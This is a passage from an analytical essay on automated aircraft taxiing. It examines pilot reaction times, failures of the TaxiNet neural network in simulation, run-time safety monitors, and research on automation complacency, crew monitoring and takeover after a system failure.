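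The formula also treats the aircraft as a single point with a constant heading error, but if the nosewheel suddenly swings to one side, the error keeps growing. An aircraft accelerating sideways at 1 m/s² moves 4 metres to the side in about 2.8 seconds, and the pilot has to act well before then.

### How quickly pilots react

The FAA's guidance on the autopilot rule specifies the "reasonable" time a pilot may take to start correcting a malfunction, and test pilots use these figures when they simulate failures. The guidance divides the response into recognition, reaction and recovery. After a sudden failure, the recognition time should normally be at least one second. In climb, cruise, descent and holding, the test pilot then waits three seconds before starting to recover. In manoeuvring flight and on approach, the wait is one second. In the last part of a landing, below about 80 feet, the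 guidance adds no delay after recognition.

These numbers are a reasonable starting point, though none of them is for taxiing. A pilot on approach would take about two seconds in total to begin a recovery, and a pilot in cruise about four. The table compares both totals with the examples above.

| Failure | Time available | With a 2 s response | With a 4 s response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed line at 10 knots | 1.7 s | 0.3 s too late | 2.3 s too late |
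| Missed line at 15 knots | 2.6 s | 0.6 s left | 1.4 s too late |
| Missed line at 30 knots | 5.1 s | 3.1 s left | 1.1 s left |
| Drift at 10 knots and 5° | 8.9 s | 6.9 s left | 4.9 s left |
| Drift at 20 knots and 10° | 2.2 s | 0.2 s left | 1.8 s too late |
| Nosewheel swings to one side | 2.8 s | 0.8 s left | 1.2 s too late |

In the last three rows, the crew must also complete the recovery in the time left, so 0.2 seconds is effectively too little. The one-second recognition time is also optimistic in most of these cases. The FAA sets it for sudden failures, which pilots can feel. For slow failures, the FAA expects pilots to notice a visible deviation, and the manufacturer must agree with the agency on how large that deviation must be. In its guidance, the FAA warns that a slow sideways motion in cruise may go unrecognised "for a significant period of time".

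For sudden autopilot failures, FAA guidance does not accept movement of the control column or wheel alone as the cue for recognition. If regulators took the same view of Boeing's tiller, which moves with the automation, they would start counting the pilot's response time only when the pilot could see or feel the aircraft itself turning.

Whether regulators choose a one-second or a three-second reaction time for taxiing matters a great deal. The FAA bases the delay on how attentive the pilot is likely to be, given the phase of flight and the pilot's other duties. One second seems defensible when the aircraft is close to obstacles and the pilot is looking out of the window. But if the lower workload that Boeing and Airbus promise leads pilots to turn to checklists or route changes, the three-second cruise figure fits better, and four of the six examples then fail. A manufacturer should not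 be able to claim both the lower workload and the shorter delay.

The figures also date back to at least 1965, when they appeared in the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1*. The circular derived them from operating procedures that required at least one pilot to monitor the aircraft and the autopilot "at all times". They therefore describe how quickly a pilot who monitors continuously should respond, and they are not evidence that pilots do monitor continuously. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association later made pilot response time one of the twelve topics in its report on human factors after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents (GAMA (2023)).

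Measured times come mostly from research on automated cars. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, reviewed 25 studies in which drivers took back control, and found an average reaction time of about three seconds. They then asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to take over when there was no emergency, which took them from about 2 seconds to about 26. Drivers who had been reading took longer, and their times varied more. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers reacted faster when the situation was urgent, and more slowly when they were holding a device or doing a task that needed their eyes.

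These results apply only partly to pilots. Pilots would probably take over sooner than the drivers did, because they are trained professionals, work in pairs, and should not be reading a magazine while monitoring. However, the drivers in most of these experiments got a signal to take over, whereas a taxi system that has misjudged its position may give none. The long times in the motorway simulator were partly due to drivers having no need to hurry, so 26 seconds would be a poor prediction for an emergency.

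The spread of reaction times probably transfers better than the average. If people typically take three seconds to react, a design that allows the crew three seconds would give roughly half of them too little time. A safety case needs the time within which nearly every crew would respond, and there seem to be no published measurements of this for airline pilots monitoring an automated taxi system.

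### How a taxiing network goes wrong

Years before the Caravan tests, Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental system for steering along a centreline, for a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. A neural network used images from a camera on the aircraft's right wing to estimate how far the aircraft was from the runway centreline and how far its heading was off. A conventional controller turned these estimates into a steering angle.

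Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. The Boeing researchers on the team did not tell their university colleagues which images they had used to train the network, so the testers had to find its gaps themselves. They simulated more than 4,000 30-second taxi runs at random times of day and in random weather. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off its heading. To pass, it had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. It passed in 55% of the runs and left the runway entirely in 9%.

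The failure rate on a normal taxi would be lower, since a normal taxi does not start 8 metres out of position. But the testers chose starting points from which recovery was always possible. When they reran the failed cases with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimates, the controller passed every time, so all of the failures came from perception.

Two of the causes were easy to find. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and it veered off the runway at an intersection with another runway, where the markings disappeared. The third cause was harder to find. On clear afternoons the system performed erratically, although the images were bright and sharp. The testers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved through the picture after noon. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the erratic behaviour stopped.

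Retraining on known failures helps, but it can also create new ones. Using a wider range of images fixed the problems with shadows and morning light. The best general version passed 83% of its runs and left the runway in 0.6%. It still failed at the intersection, so the team trained another version with extra images from there. This one passed 86%, but it typically strayed several metres from the centreline at the intersection and did worse than before on the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, adding intersection images to an existing training set lowered the pass rate to 73%, compared with 85% when the team added general images.

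Fremont and colleagues described TaxiNet as a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy, and a 14% failure rate as clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. These figures are not an estimate for Boeing's present system, which also uses lidar and a map. The causes of the failures are more informative than the rates, because shadows, intersections and worn markings occur at every airport. The tests also took place on a runway, which is much wider than a taxiway. Straying several metres matters little on a runway, but on a taxiway with 4 metres of wheel clearance it could put the aircraft on the grass.

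Later researchers found more failures of the same kind. Fremont and colleagues had found that adding a single tyre mark to the runway made almost no difference. But when Torfah, Junges and colleagues simulated a TaxiNet system in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021), a long stretch of black skid marks covering the centreline sent the aircraft off the runway. *SAVER* (2024), a study of methods for verifying neural networks, found that random noise in the camera image kept TaxiNet from reliably returning to the centreline. The simulated aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline and was less than 90% likely to be within 1 metre of it after taxiing 100 metres.

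Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, searched for failures more systematically by computing the starting positions from which TaxiNet would leave the runway within ten seconds. They tested five simulated runways in clear and overcast weather, in the morning, evening and at night. In one case, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft towards it. At night, the aircraft taxied correctly from the same starting point because the marking was too dark for the network to detect. From other starting points, darkness hid the real centreline and the aircraft ran off the runway. A rule such as "do not use the system at night" would therefore have prevented some failures but not others.

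An aircraft following the wrong line may look, for the first few seconds, as if it is making a normal correction. In this simulation, the aircraft moved at 5 metres per second, about 10 knots, and the runway edge was 10 metres from the centreline. With a heading error of 10 degrees, it would reach the edge in 11.5 seconds. On a taxiway with 4 metres of wheel clearance, the same error would leave 4.6 seconds.

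### Braking before the crew reacts

Automatic braking can give the crew more time. An aircraft on the ground can usually stop safely, and a computer can apply the brakes much sooner than a person. A run-time monitor is separate software that checks the main system while it operates and switches to a simpler, safer behaviour if something looks wrong. If the monitor stops the aircraft, the crew can take several minutes to understand the problem instead of two seconds.

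*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the most relevant demonstration, which used Boeing's technology. The avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace built monitors around a taxiing network. Three of them estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline independently of the network. One uses GPS, one finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and one adds up the aircraft's accelerations, measured by its inertial sensors. The software uses whichever estimate currently has the highest confidence, predicts where the aircraft is heading, and commands it to carry on, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft does not have to stop for every brief error.

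To test the monitors, the team deliberately trained the network poorly. They trained it only on morning images and had it taxi at 4 p.m., then trained it only on afternoon images and had it taxi at noon. The monitors intervened both times. Collins Aerospace says the demonstration ran on Boeing's "Deep Taxi" platform and that the monitoring kept the system safe despite the simulated defect.

This shows that the idea can work on a few chosen faults. It does not measure how often the monitors would miss a failure or stop an aircraft that was taxiing correctly. Snow or worn paint could also defeat the network and the image-processing monitor together, since both look for the same line. The system would then have to rely on GPS, which Airbus found not robust enough on its own. Inertial estimates get worse the longer they run without a correction. Cofer himself asked whether monitors and backup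 systems can be easier to verify than the network they guard.

Other teams have built monitors that learn from data which conditions are dangerous. The first version by Torfah and colleagues used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. After 500 simulated runs, it had learned to raise the alarm mainly on clear afternoons, when the shadow was in view, but it missed the skid marks. A second version also received information about skid marks and switched to a safe controller after the aircraft had rolled over them for a while. This worked well in the simulation, but the safe controller was software standing in for a human pilot, and it took over at once and steered correctly. The experiment therefore did not test whether a crew could do the same when a monitor hands back control.

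Every monitor also involves a tradeoff between missed failures and false alarms. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a detector on images from three runways and tested it on those and two others, all at a time of day not included in the training images. It caught an average of 98% of the images that would lead to a failure, and 99% after they made it more cautious. On a San Francisco runway that was not in the training data, the cautious version caught 99.9% of them in clear weather but classified only 72% of all images correctly, so nearly all of its errors were false alarms. Because a system that braked for each false alarm would hardly move, designers could require several alarms in a row before braking, but waiting for them uses up some of the time that the monitor was supposed to save.

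Another approach is to predict trouble a little earlier. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a model that calculates the probability that a simulated aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline as it taxis. The model can also project this probability a short time ahead. The system could slow the aircraft if the probability fell, before the aircraft had strayed.

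A monitor can also correct the steering and keep the aircraft moving. In *GUARDIAN* (2026), small, deliberate changes to the input caused a simulated taxiing system to steer the aircraft out of its safe area. A filter that calculated where the aircraft might really be, and adjusted the steering command accordingly, kept it on the runway. Each calculation took about 0.03 seconds, compared with a pilot's two seconds, which would leave nearly all of the 1.7 seconds in the hold-short example for braking.

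However, the monitors in these taxiing demonstrations checked only whether the aircraft was staying near its centreline or on the runway, so they would not flag an aircraft that rolled straight over a hold-short line. A second monitor with a map of the lines could catch a failure to brake. Neither monitor would help if the system had misinterpreted the controller's instruction as a clearance to cross, because the steering and the decision not to stop would both look correct. The crew's own memory of the clearance is still the main protection on board against that error.

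Software monitors also change the argument about responsibility. If the aircraft is safe because software brakes within a fraction of a second, its safety does not depend on the crew's ability to override the system. It could remain safe even in a whole class of sudden failures where the crew had no time to override. That would be good engineering, but the manufacturer could not then cite the override as evidence that the crew had control in those failures.

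It would also make the monitor the part that most needs proof. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, judged that complex neural networks, such as those that process images, could not yet meet the assurance objectives for critical aircraft functions. He listed run-time monitoring among the tools that might help. By then his team had moved from demonstrating taxiing to demonstrating avoidance of other aircraft in flight.

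### Where stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a safe response on most of the airport, but not on an active runway. Suppose an A350-1000, which is 74 metres long, crosses a runway at 15 knots. It travels about 254 metres from the hold-short line on one side until its tail passes the line on the other, and this takes 33 seconds. If another aircraft is two nautical miles from the runway and approaching at 140 knots when the crossing begins, it will arrive in 51 seconds, 18 seconds after the A350 has cleared.

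If a monitor stops the aircraft partway across the runway because of a false alarm, it quickly uses up that margin. The aircraft has to slow down, the crew has to find out why, and the engines need time to get more than 200 tonnes moving again. If this takes longer than 18 seconds, the crew of the landing aircraft has to see the stopped aircraft, or hear about it from the controller, and break off the landing. They usually can, but the crossing aircraft's safety then depends on people outside it. An aircraft that has just landed has a similar problem if it stops before its tail is clear of the runway.

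One stated aim of Cofer's design is to minimise unnecessary stops on the runway, and it includes the command to slow down partly for that reason. A sensible system might also do its most cautious checking before the hold-short line, where a stop does little harm. Once across the line, it would keep moving unless it was about to leave the pavement or hit something. This would reduce the number of bad stops but could not rule them out, since the software may mistake a false obstacle for a real one. If it stopped for a false obstacle, the crew would have a few seconds to decide whether the way ahead was clear.

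## Whether crews notice that automation is failing

A crew with a working override and enough time to use it still has to notice that something is wrong. Pilots can usually feel a sudden failure, but the only sign of a slower one, such as a turn onto the wrong taxiway, may be a difference between what the aircraft is doing and what it should be doing. The third premise, that the crew will notice, therefore assumes that at least one pilot is comparing the two when the failure happens.

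### Why watching is harder than steering

A monitoring pilot, unlike one steering by hand, rarely finds out that their attention has slipped, because a lapse has no consequences unless it happens during a failure. The *Flight Path Monitoring Guide* lists this lack of feedback as a barrier to good monitoring, along with time pressure and pilots' poor understanding of autopilot modes. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an industry working group wrote the guide because too many accidents still involved ineffective monitoring.

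The classic account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants but includes some examples from flight decks. Designers often see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and has to watch for failures in the rest. But according to laboratory studies Bainbridge cited, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the basic monitoring. Somebody must then notice if the alarm fails, and operators will not monitor it effectively either once it has worked for a long time.

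Bainbridge also doubted that a monitor could judge what the computer was doing, and concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task". If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and from more information, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. And if the designers used a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whether the person's decision or the computer's should prevail when they differ.

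This second argument applies to only part of taxiing. A captain can judge whether an aircraft is on its centreline, but it is harder to judge whether a wingtip will clear a parked aircraft, because the pilots may be unable to see the wingtip and the system's lidar may measure the gap better than they can. If the captain thinks the gap is too small and the system keeps taxiing, the captain has a reason to stop but no good way of knowing whether the gap really is too small.

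The argument about attention is harder to answer. Airbus says aircraft taxi for a little over 20 minutes on average, which is less than Bainbridge's half hour. However, Casner and Schooler (2015) point out in *Vigilance impossible* that most of the decline in vigilance in laboratory studies comes within the first 15 minutes. Failures of a certified taxi system would also be much rarer than the events in those studies. If the system needed the crew's help once in 10,000 taxis, a pilot who taxied 800 times a year would meet such a failure about once every twelve years, and might never have seen one outside a simulator.

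Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a dragging brake pulls the aircraft to the left, a pilot steering by hand has to keep turning the tiller to the right and soon wonders why. An automated system makes the same correction without alerting the crew, and the aircraft stays on the centreline until the nosewheel can turn no further. Bainbridge called this camouflage, and wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual corrections and to "fail obviously". Boeing's tiller moves with the automation, so it would sit slightly off-centre, which a pilot with a hand on it might feel. That would not help if the system were following the wrong line, because the tiller would then move as it does in a normal turn.

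Monitoring also takes skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) highlights Bainbridge's argument that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. The first crews to use an automated taxi system would have years of experience taxiing by hand, but later crews might have much less.

### Complacency in the laboratory

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its possible failures warrant, usually because it has been reliable. To produce it in an experiment, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults do three tasks at once on a computer. They did two by hand, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick and managing the fuel in a set of tanks. The third was to watch four gauges for faults, and software did most of that for them.

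When the software detected a fault, it lit a red warning and fixed the problem. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off-centre and press a key. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant, at 14 faults caught per block for some participants and nine for the others. For the second group, it alternated between these two rates.

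The two groups did about equally well at first. From the second block on, the constant-reliability group detected significantly fewer of the faults that the software had missed, while the varying-reliability group soon detected more than 80% of them. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

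People whose software missed a constant seven faults every ten minutes did about as badly as people whose software missed a constant two, with no significant difference between them. So within this range, people seem to have checked less because the software behaved the same way all the time, not because it was especially good.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of the same kind, with 40 people and four half-hour sessions. After about 20 minutes with the automation, people were again much worse at detecting its failures when its reliability was constant. But when watching the gauges was their only task, they detected the failures very efficiently, and constant reliability made no difference.

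This last result is probably the most important for taxiing. It suggests that complacency comes from dividing attention between a task that needs constant work and one that seems to need none. A pilot who only monitored the taxi system might therefore do well, but one who also ran checklists and answered the radio would be closer to the people who did badly.

Airline crews might do better than these participants because they have more training and much more at stake. In the 1992 experiment, participants sat at a desktop computer with little practice, and the experimenters told them to concentrate on the two manual tasks, which probably encouraged them to neglect the gauges. But crews might do worse if their automation rarely fails. Even the most reliable software in the experiment failed twice every ten minutes, which regularly reminded participants that it was fallible. Parasuraman and colleagues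 thought complacency could still limit performance if the automation were between 99% and 100% reliable.

Their 1992 report includes another experiment that resembles steering more closely. Software sometimes took over one of the three tasks completely and occasionally did it slightly wrong. People whose joystick task was automated later reported half of the times the target drifted, while those whose fuel task was automated reported only a quarter of the errors. The experimenters deliberately did not ask about errors after every block, so these figures may understate what people would notice if they were looking for them.

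Complacency is not necessarily a character flaw. Some psychologists think people shift their attention to wherever it seems most useful, and by that standard it is reasonable to look less often at something that almost never goes wrong. A coding manual for American aviation incident reports took a more critical view, defining complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to a lack of vigilance. Looking less often is still risky because a rare failure can be serious, and a pilot can't learn how serious from hundreds of normal taxis.

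### What airline pilots miss

Casner and Schooler put 16 active Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a full-motion simulator. Each served as the pilot monitoring while another pilot flew. One of their standard duties was to call out when the aircraft was approaching or leaving an assigned altitude. Airlines treat these callouts as an indicator of how well a pilot is monitoring.

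The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%. Only one of the 16 pilots made all nine callouts. Unlike in the laboratory studies, performance did not decline during the flight segments, which each lasted about 16 minutes. Casner and Schooler attribute this to the pilots never having a long, uninterrupted watch. In about a fifth of the moments sampled, the pilots were talking to someone or operating equipment.

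These interruptions also caused misses. Pilots made 82% of callouts when they were free, compared with 42% when they were busy with something else. Schooler told UC Santa Barbara (2015), his university, that long stretches of monitoring are draining and that interruptions relieve the monotony but also lead to lapses.

Even the pilots who were free missed nearly one callout in five. About every two minutes, the experimenters asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and 36% of the time it was something unrelated to the flight. Pilots often let their thoughts drift when no callout was due soon, which did little harm. But their thoughts also wandered during the arrival, when each altitude followed directly on the last, and they missed callouts.

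The 25% figure shows that skilled people miss routine things in a task they know well, even while someone is watching them. It is not an estimate of how often an airline crew would miss a failing taxi system, because a missed callout is less serious than a missed danger, and a pilot may know the altitude without saying it. The other pilot was also working for the experimenters and did not volunteer help.

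In an earlier experiment, reported in *Thoughts in flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had 18 pilots fly a simulated arrival into New York, using the automation as they saw fit, and asked each one eight times what they were thinking about. When more of the descent was automated, 56% of the answers concerned the flight ahead, compared with 29% when the pilots planned the descent themselves. This supports the manufacturers' argument that automation frees pilots to think about more important things.

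Pilots reported unrelated thoughts about equally often at both levels of automation, but more often when the flight was going well. Pilots on course to meet their next altitude and speed reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time, compared with 7% for pilots about to miss those targets. The figure reached 25% when nobody was operating the automation's controls. These percentages are rough because there were only 144 answers in total. Still, an automated taxi is going well nearly all the time and rarely needs anyone to operate its controls, so it combines the two conditions in which the pilots' minds wandered most.

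### How much attention a taxiing crew can spare

Crews have other work to do while taxiing, which limits how closely they can monitor the automation. *Towards Autonomous Airport Surface Operations*, a presentation by Foyle, Hooey and Bakowski from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes other flight-deck work, including checklists, callouts and starting the second engine. If the departure runway changes, the crew also has to deal with new data before take-off. Monitoring is therefore harder on departure than in EASA's example of an arrival, when the crew has no take-off to prepare for. Research that Casner and Schooler cite found that even a momentary diversion often makes people forget what they were about to do. A first officer who means to check the next hold-short line after a radio call may forget to do it.

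Foyle and colleagues summarise simulations in which pilots taxied by hand but had to reach points on the airport at set times. In one, controllers included a speed, such as 14 knots, in the taxi clearance. The 18 pilots had to stay within 1.5 knots of that speed and change speed at a fixed rate. They reached the points on time, but 14 of the 18 rated the procedure unsafe. The researchers concluded that a captain cannot track speed that closely while also navigating and staying clear of other aircraft.

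These pilots were steering, so the result does not show that monitoring an automated taxi is unsafe. It could even support automation, and Foyle and colleagues call this kind of taxiing a candidate for it. But it also shows how quickly the seemingly small task of watching one number can use up the attention a pilot needs for the view outside. An airline that told its monitoring pilots to compare every speed with its target would recreate part of this problem.

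The researchers then replaced the speed commands with a map that showed a band around the aircraft's expected position. Pilots only had to stay inside the band, which they could check with a glance. They rated this version at least 4.7 out of 5 for safety, yet they spent 35% to 37% of the time looking inside the cockpit, compared with 19% in an earlier simulation with only an ordinary map. Pilots' safety ratings may therefore be a poor measure of how much a display distracts them.

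The closest experiment to automated taxiing is in Bernatzky's (2019) *Automation Concept for Cockpit Crew Integration into Trajectory-Based Dispatch Towing*, which proposed an automated vehicle that would tow an airliner along a route at planned speeds while the pilots stayed in charge. In a simulator in Darmstadt, 24 airline pilots each did one conventional taxi and four towing runs, one for each combination of manual or automatic steering and braking. All four combinations were workable. Automating the brakes improved the pilots' performance and their awareness of traffic, but automating the steering had no significant effect on either. Bernatzky assessed awareness of traffic from reaction times.

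This is the best direct support for the claim that automating part of a taxi can free a pilot to look outside. It also suggests the benefit may come mostly from automating speed control. If so, a system that controlled the brakes and thrust but left the steering to the pilot might give much of the benefit and keep one pilot looking at the taxiway. Pilots who expected a larger safety benefit were also more willing to hand over speed control.

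However, Bernatzky's hypotheses concerned performance, traffic awareness, satisfaction and acceptance. Testing the third premise would require a further experiment, such as one in which a tug fails to brake before a runway and researchers count how many pilots notice in time. No published experiment seems to have done this with airline pilots and an automated taxi system and recorded where the pilots were looking when the system failed.

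### What the crew needs to see

To notice a failure, a pilot has to compare what the aircraft does with what it is meant to do. On a taxiway, the pilot can see where the aircraft is but not what the system is about to do. Foyle and colleagues therefore want displays that show at a glance what the aircraft is meant to do next, such as stop, turn or wait at an active runway.

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which contains the Boeing example, sets similar requirements. Boeing's system has to give the pilot its intentions, goals, picture of the situation and constraints in real time. More generally, EASA expects a system to indicate how confident it is in its outputs and to check whether its inputs are within the conditions for which its designers can guarantee its performance. For a taxi system, this means four kinds of information, each of which would reveal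 only some failures.

| What the display shows | Failure it could reveal | Failure it could leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Planned route | A misheard clearance or a wrong turn | A position error that makes the aircraft appear to be on its route |
| Detected obstacles and markings | A truck that is visible ahead but absent from the display | An obstacle beside a wingtip that the pilots cannot see either |
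| Next action | No stop planned at a hold-short line | A planned stop that the brakes then fail to carry out |
| Confidence | Fog, worn paint or an unfamiliar marking that makes the system unsure | An error that the system makes with high confidence |

Bainbridge objected to displays of this kind because operators will not watch them if they think a failure is very unlikely, and because a computer that can calculate the correct values could do the comparison itself and sound an alarm. On the taxiway, this objection holds for a speed limit or a distance from the centreline. It is less convincing where the pilots have information that the system lacks, such as what they heard from the controller or can see out of the window. The route and the next action are therefore probably the most useful things to display.

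Missed obstacles are harder for crews to notice. A neural network that detects objects lists what it has found, so if it misses a baggage cart, the display looks exactly as it would on an empty taxiway. Other software can often flag a broken conventional sensor because its data stop or show impossible values, but when a network misses a cart, the camera, the computer and the display may all be working normally.

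The pilot can discover the miss only by looking outside, seeing the cart and realising that it is not on the display. The display then helps only by showing that the system will not stop, and it may have done harm if the pilot had started to watch it instead of the taxiway. Pilots also cannot easily learn when to be suspicious, because the conditions that make these networks fail differ from those that make it hard for a person to see. The TaxiNet prototype steered erratically on clear afternoons because of the aircraft's own shadow, which no pilot would have taken for a hazard.

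A confidence figure can help crews notice some of these failures. Software can estimate the uncertainty caused by noisy data and, separately, how much an image differs from those it was trained on. But both figures are estimates, and confidence may be high even when a network mistakes a side marking for the centreline. An overall confidence figure also doesn't show where in the image the problem is.

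EASA's document includes a better idea, from a landing system by the company Daedalean. Its display shows the pilot an enlarged picture of the runway, with the corners marked where the software has located them. If the corners are in the right places, which a pilot can check at a glance, the guidance will be accurate. The system disables its output when the software's uncertainty is too high. A taxi system could similarly draw the centreline it is following over a camera picture of the taxiway. A pilot looking at the display could then see if the line was in the wrong place, even when the software's uncertainty was low.

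Alarms remove that requirement, but they work badly for rare events unless they are extremely accurate. Suppose a dangerous failure occurs in one taxi in 10,000, and an alarm catches 99% of these failures but also goes off in 1% of normal taxis. In a million taxis there would be 99 correct alarms and almost 10,000 false ones, so about 99% of alarms would be false. For even half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 normal taxis. Crews who hear mostly false alarms learn to ignore them or switch the system off.

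### Whether monitoring can work better

A defender of automated taxiing can point out that crews also miss things when they steer by hand. Bainbridge accepted this for industrial plants, where operators in manual control notice changes in whatever they use to control the process but may be just as poor at noticing other changes. A captain who is steering will see the aircraft drift off the centreline, but can still misremember the clearance and cross a hold-short line.

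The fair comparison is therefore between the errors crews make when taxiing by hand and the system failures they miss. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a system fails dangerously once in 10,000 taxis and the crew misses a quarter of these failures. One failure then goes uncaught in every 40,000 taxis. If a better system fails dangerously once in 100,000 taxis and the crew, trusting it more, misses three quarters of the failures, one goes uncaught in about every 133,000. The second arrangement is more than three times as safe, even though the crew is much worse at monitoring. So poor monitoring does not by itself count against automated taxiing, although it still counts against the third premise.

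Assigning a second pilot to monitor is a more direct way to catch failures. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 became absorbed in a burned-out indicator light and did not notice that the aircraft was slowly descending into the Everglades. According to Casner and Schooler, airlines responded by making one pilot responsible for flying and the other for monitoring. SKYbrary's *Flight Path Monitoring* (2025) defines monitoring to include watching the other pilot and intervening in time.

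Two monitors are better than one, but by less than simple multiplication suggests. If each pilot misses a quarter of failures independently, both miss about 6%. But pilots on the same flight deck hear the same radio call, look at the same checklist and share the same belief about where they are. If p is each pilot's chance of missing a failure and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is:

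p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each of two pilots has a 25% chance of missing a failure, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss it is almost 16%. In 2013 the crew of an airliner approaching San Francisco didn't notice that its speed had become unsafe, although a simple instrument in front of them showed it and more than the usual two pilots were aboard.

With automated taxiing, neither pilot would be steering, so neither would have to look outside to keep the aircraft on the pavement. But the system would read clearances back, which could leave the second pilot less busy on the radio and more able to monitor. It is uncertain whether crews would use the time that way, given what Casner and Schooler found about pilots with time to spare.

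Airlines could also add checks to force pilots to pay attention, but simple checks have a poor record. Plant managers have long required operators to log readings, and Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The altitude callouts are a check of this kind, and the pilots in the simulator missed a quarter of them. However, Casner and Schooler suspected that asking pilots about their thoughts reminded them of the next callout, so a well-timed prompt may help a little.

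A check would probably work better if the pilot could pass it only by making the comparison. Before each runway, for example, the pilot could enter from memory whether the aircraft has clearance to cross, without seeing the system's answer. If the two answers differed, the aircraft would hold short. This would protect against a misheard clearance even if the pilot had not been watching the display. But it would add work at a busy moment, and pilots might learn to press "hold" or "cross" out of habit.

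Automation would lose its purpose if crews had to check everything it did. Bainbridge described an experiment in which performance got worse with computer assistance, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's. She also warned against making a system fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Simulating failures in training avoids that problem, but pilots who expect failures in the simulator may still not expect them on an ordinary day at the gate.

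Another option is to have pilots taxi by hand for part of the route. In the first of their 1992 experiments, Parasuraman and colleagues switched tasks between manual and automatic control every ten minutes. Automating one task improved performance on some of the others, although this benefit faded with practice. People did not do significantly worse when they returned to manual control. The experiment supports the idea only indirectly, because it did not test whether switching helps people detect failures.

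An airline that tried this would have to choose which part of the taxi to do by hand. Runway crossings are the strongest candidate, because a missed failure there could be catastrophic and a pilot who is steering is certain to be looking outside. The crew would take over while the aircraft was stopped at the hold-short line, where they would have time to confirm the clearance before moving.

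## Whether crews act well once they take over

The fourth premise is that a crew that takes over will do better than the system it replaces. Airline pilots taxi by hand every day, but they may do it less well when they have to take over from software at a moment they did not choose. They may not know exactly where the aircraft is or what it was about to do. A sudden failure may startle them, and after some years of automated taxiing they may be out of practice.

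### Picking up where the system stopped

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. Pilots build it up as they steer an aircraft along its route. A pilot who takes over from the automated system at an intersection may be what psychologists call "out of the loop", and may first have to work out which taxiway the aircraft is on, where the route goes, whether there is a clearance to cross the next runway, and whether the thrust is still automatic.

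Researchers usually study this problem by automating a task and then making the automation fail. In a 1995 experiment, an expert system helped people with a navigation task and then broke down. People with poorer situation awareness made decisions more slowly afterwards, and how much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared many ways of dividing a computer-based control task between a person and a machine. Having the machine carry out the actions helped most in normal operation, but it hurt people's recovery when the machine failed.

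Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. More automation was associated with better routine performance (average rank correlation +0.51) and worse performance after the automation failed (−0.34). These correlations measure how consistently performance changed with the degree of automation, not how much it changed.

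The tradeoff looked sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do, with correlations of +0.68 and −0.90. However, only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so there is little evidence for the second figure. If the difference between the two kinds of automation is real, Boeing's taxi system is the kind that leaves crews less able to handle a breakdown, because it plans the route, decides when to turn and brake, and then does the turning and braking. A display that showed the route and left the steering to the pilot would be the other kind.

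It is uncertain whether any of this applies to professionals. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, according to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), the two researchers then analysed a simulator experiment in which licensed nuclear power plant crews followed realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. They found that more automation improved the crews' situation awareness and did not worsen their handling of failures.

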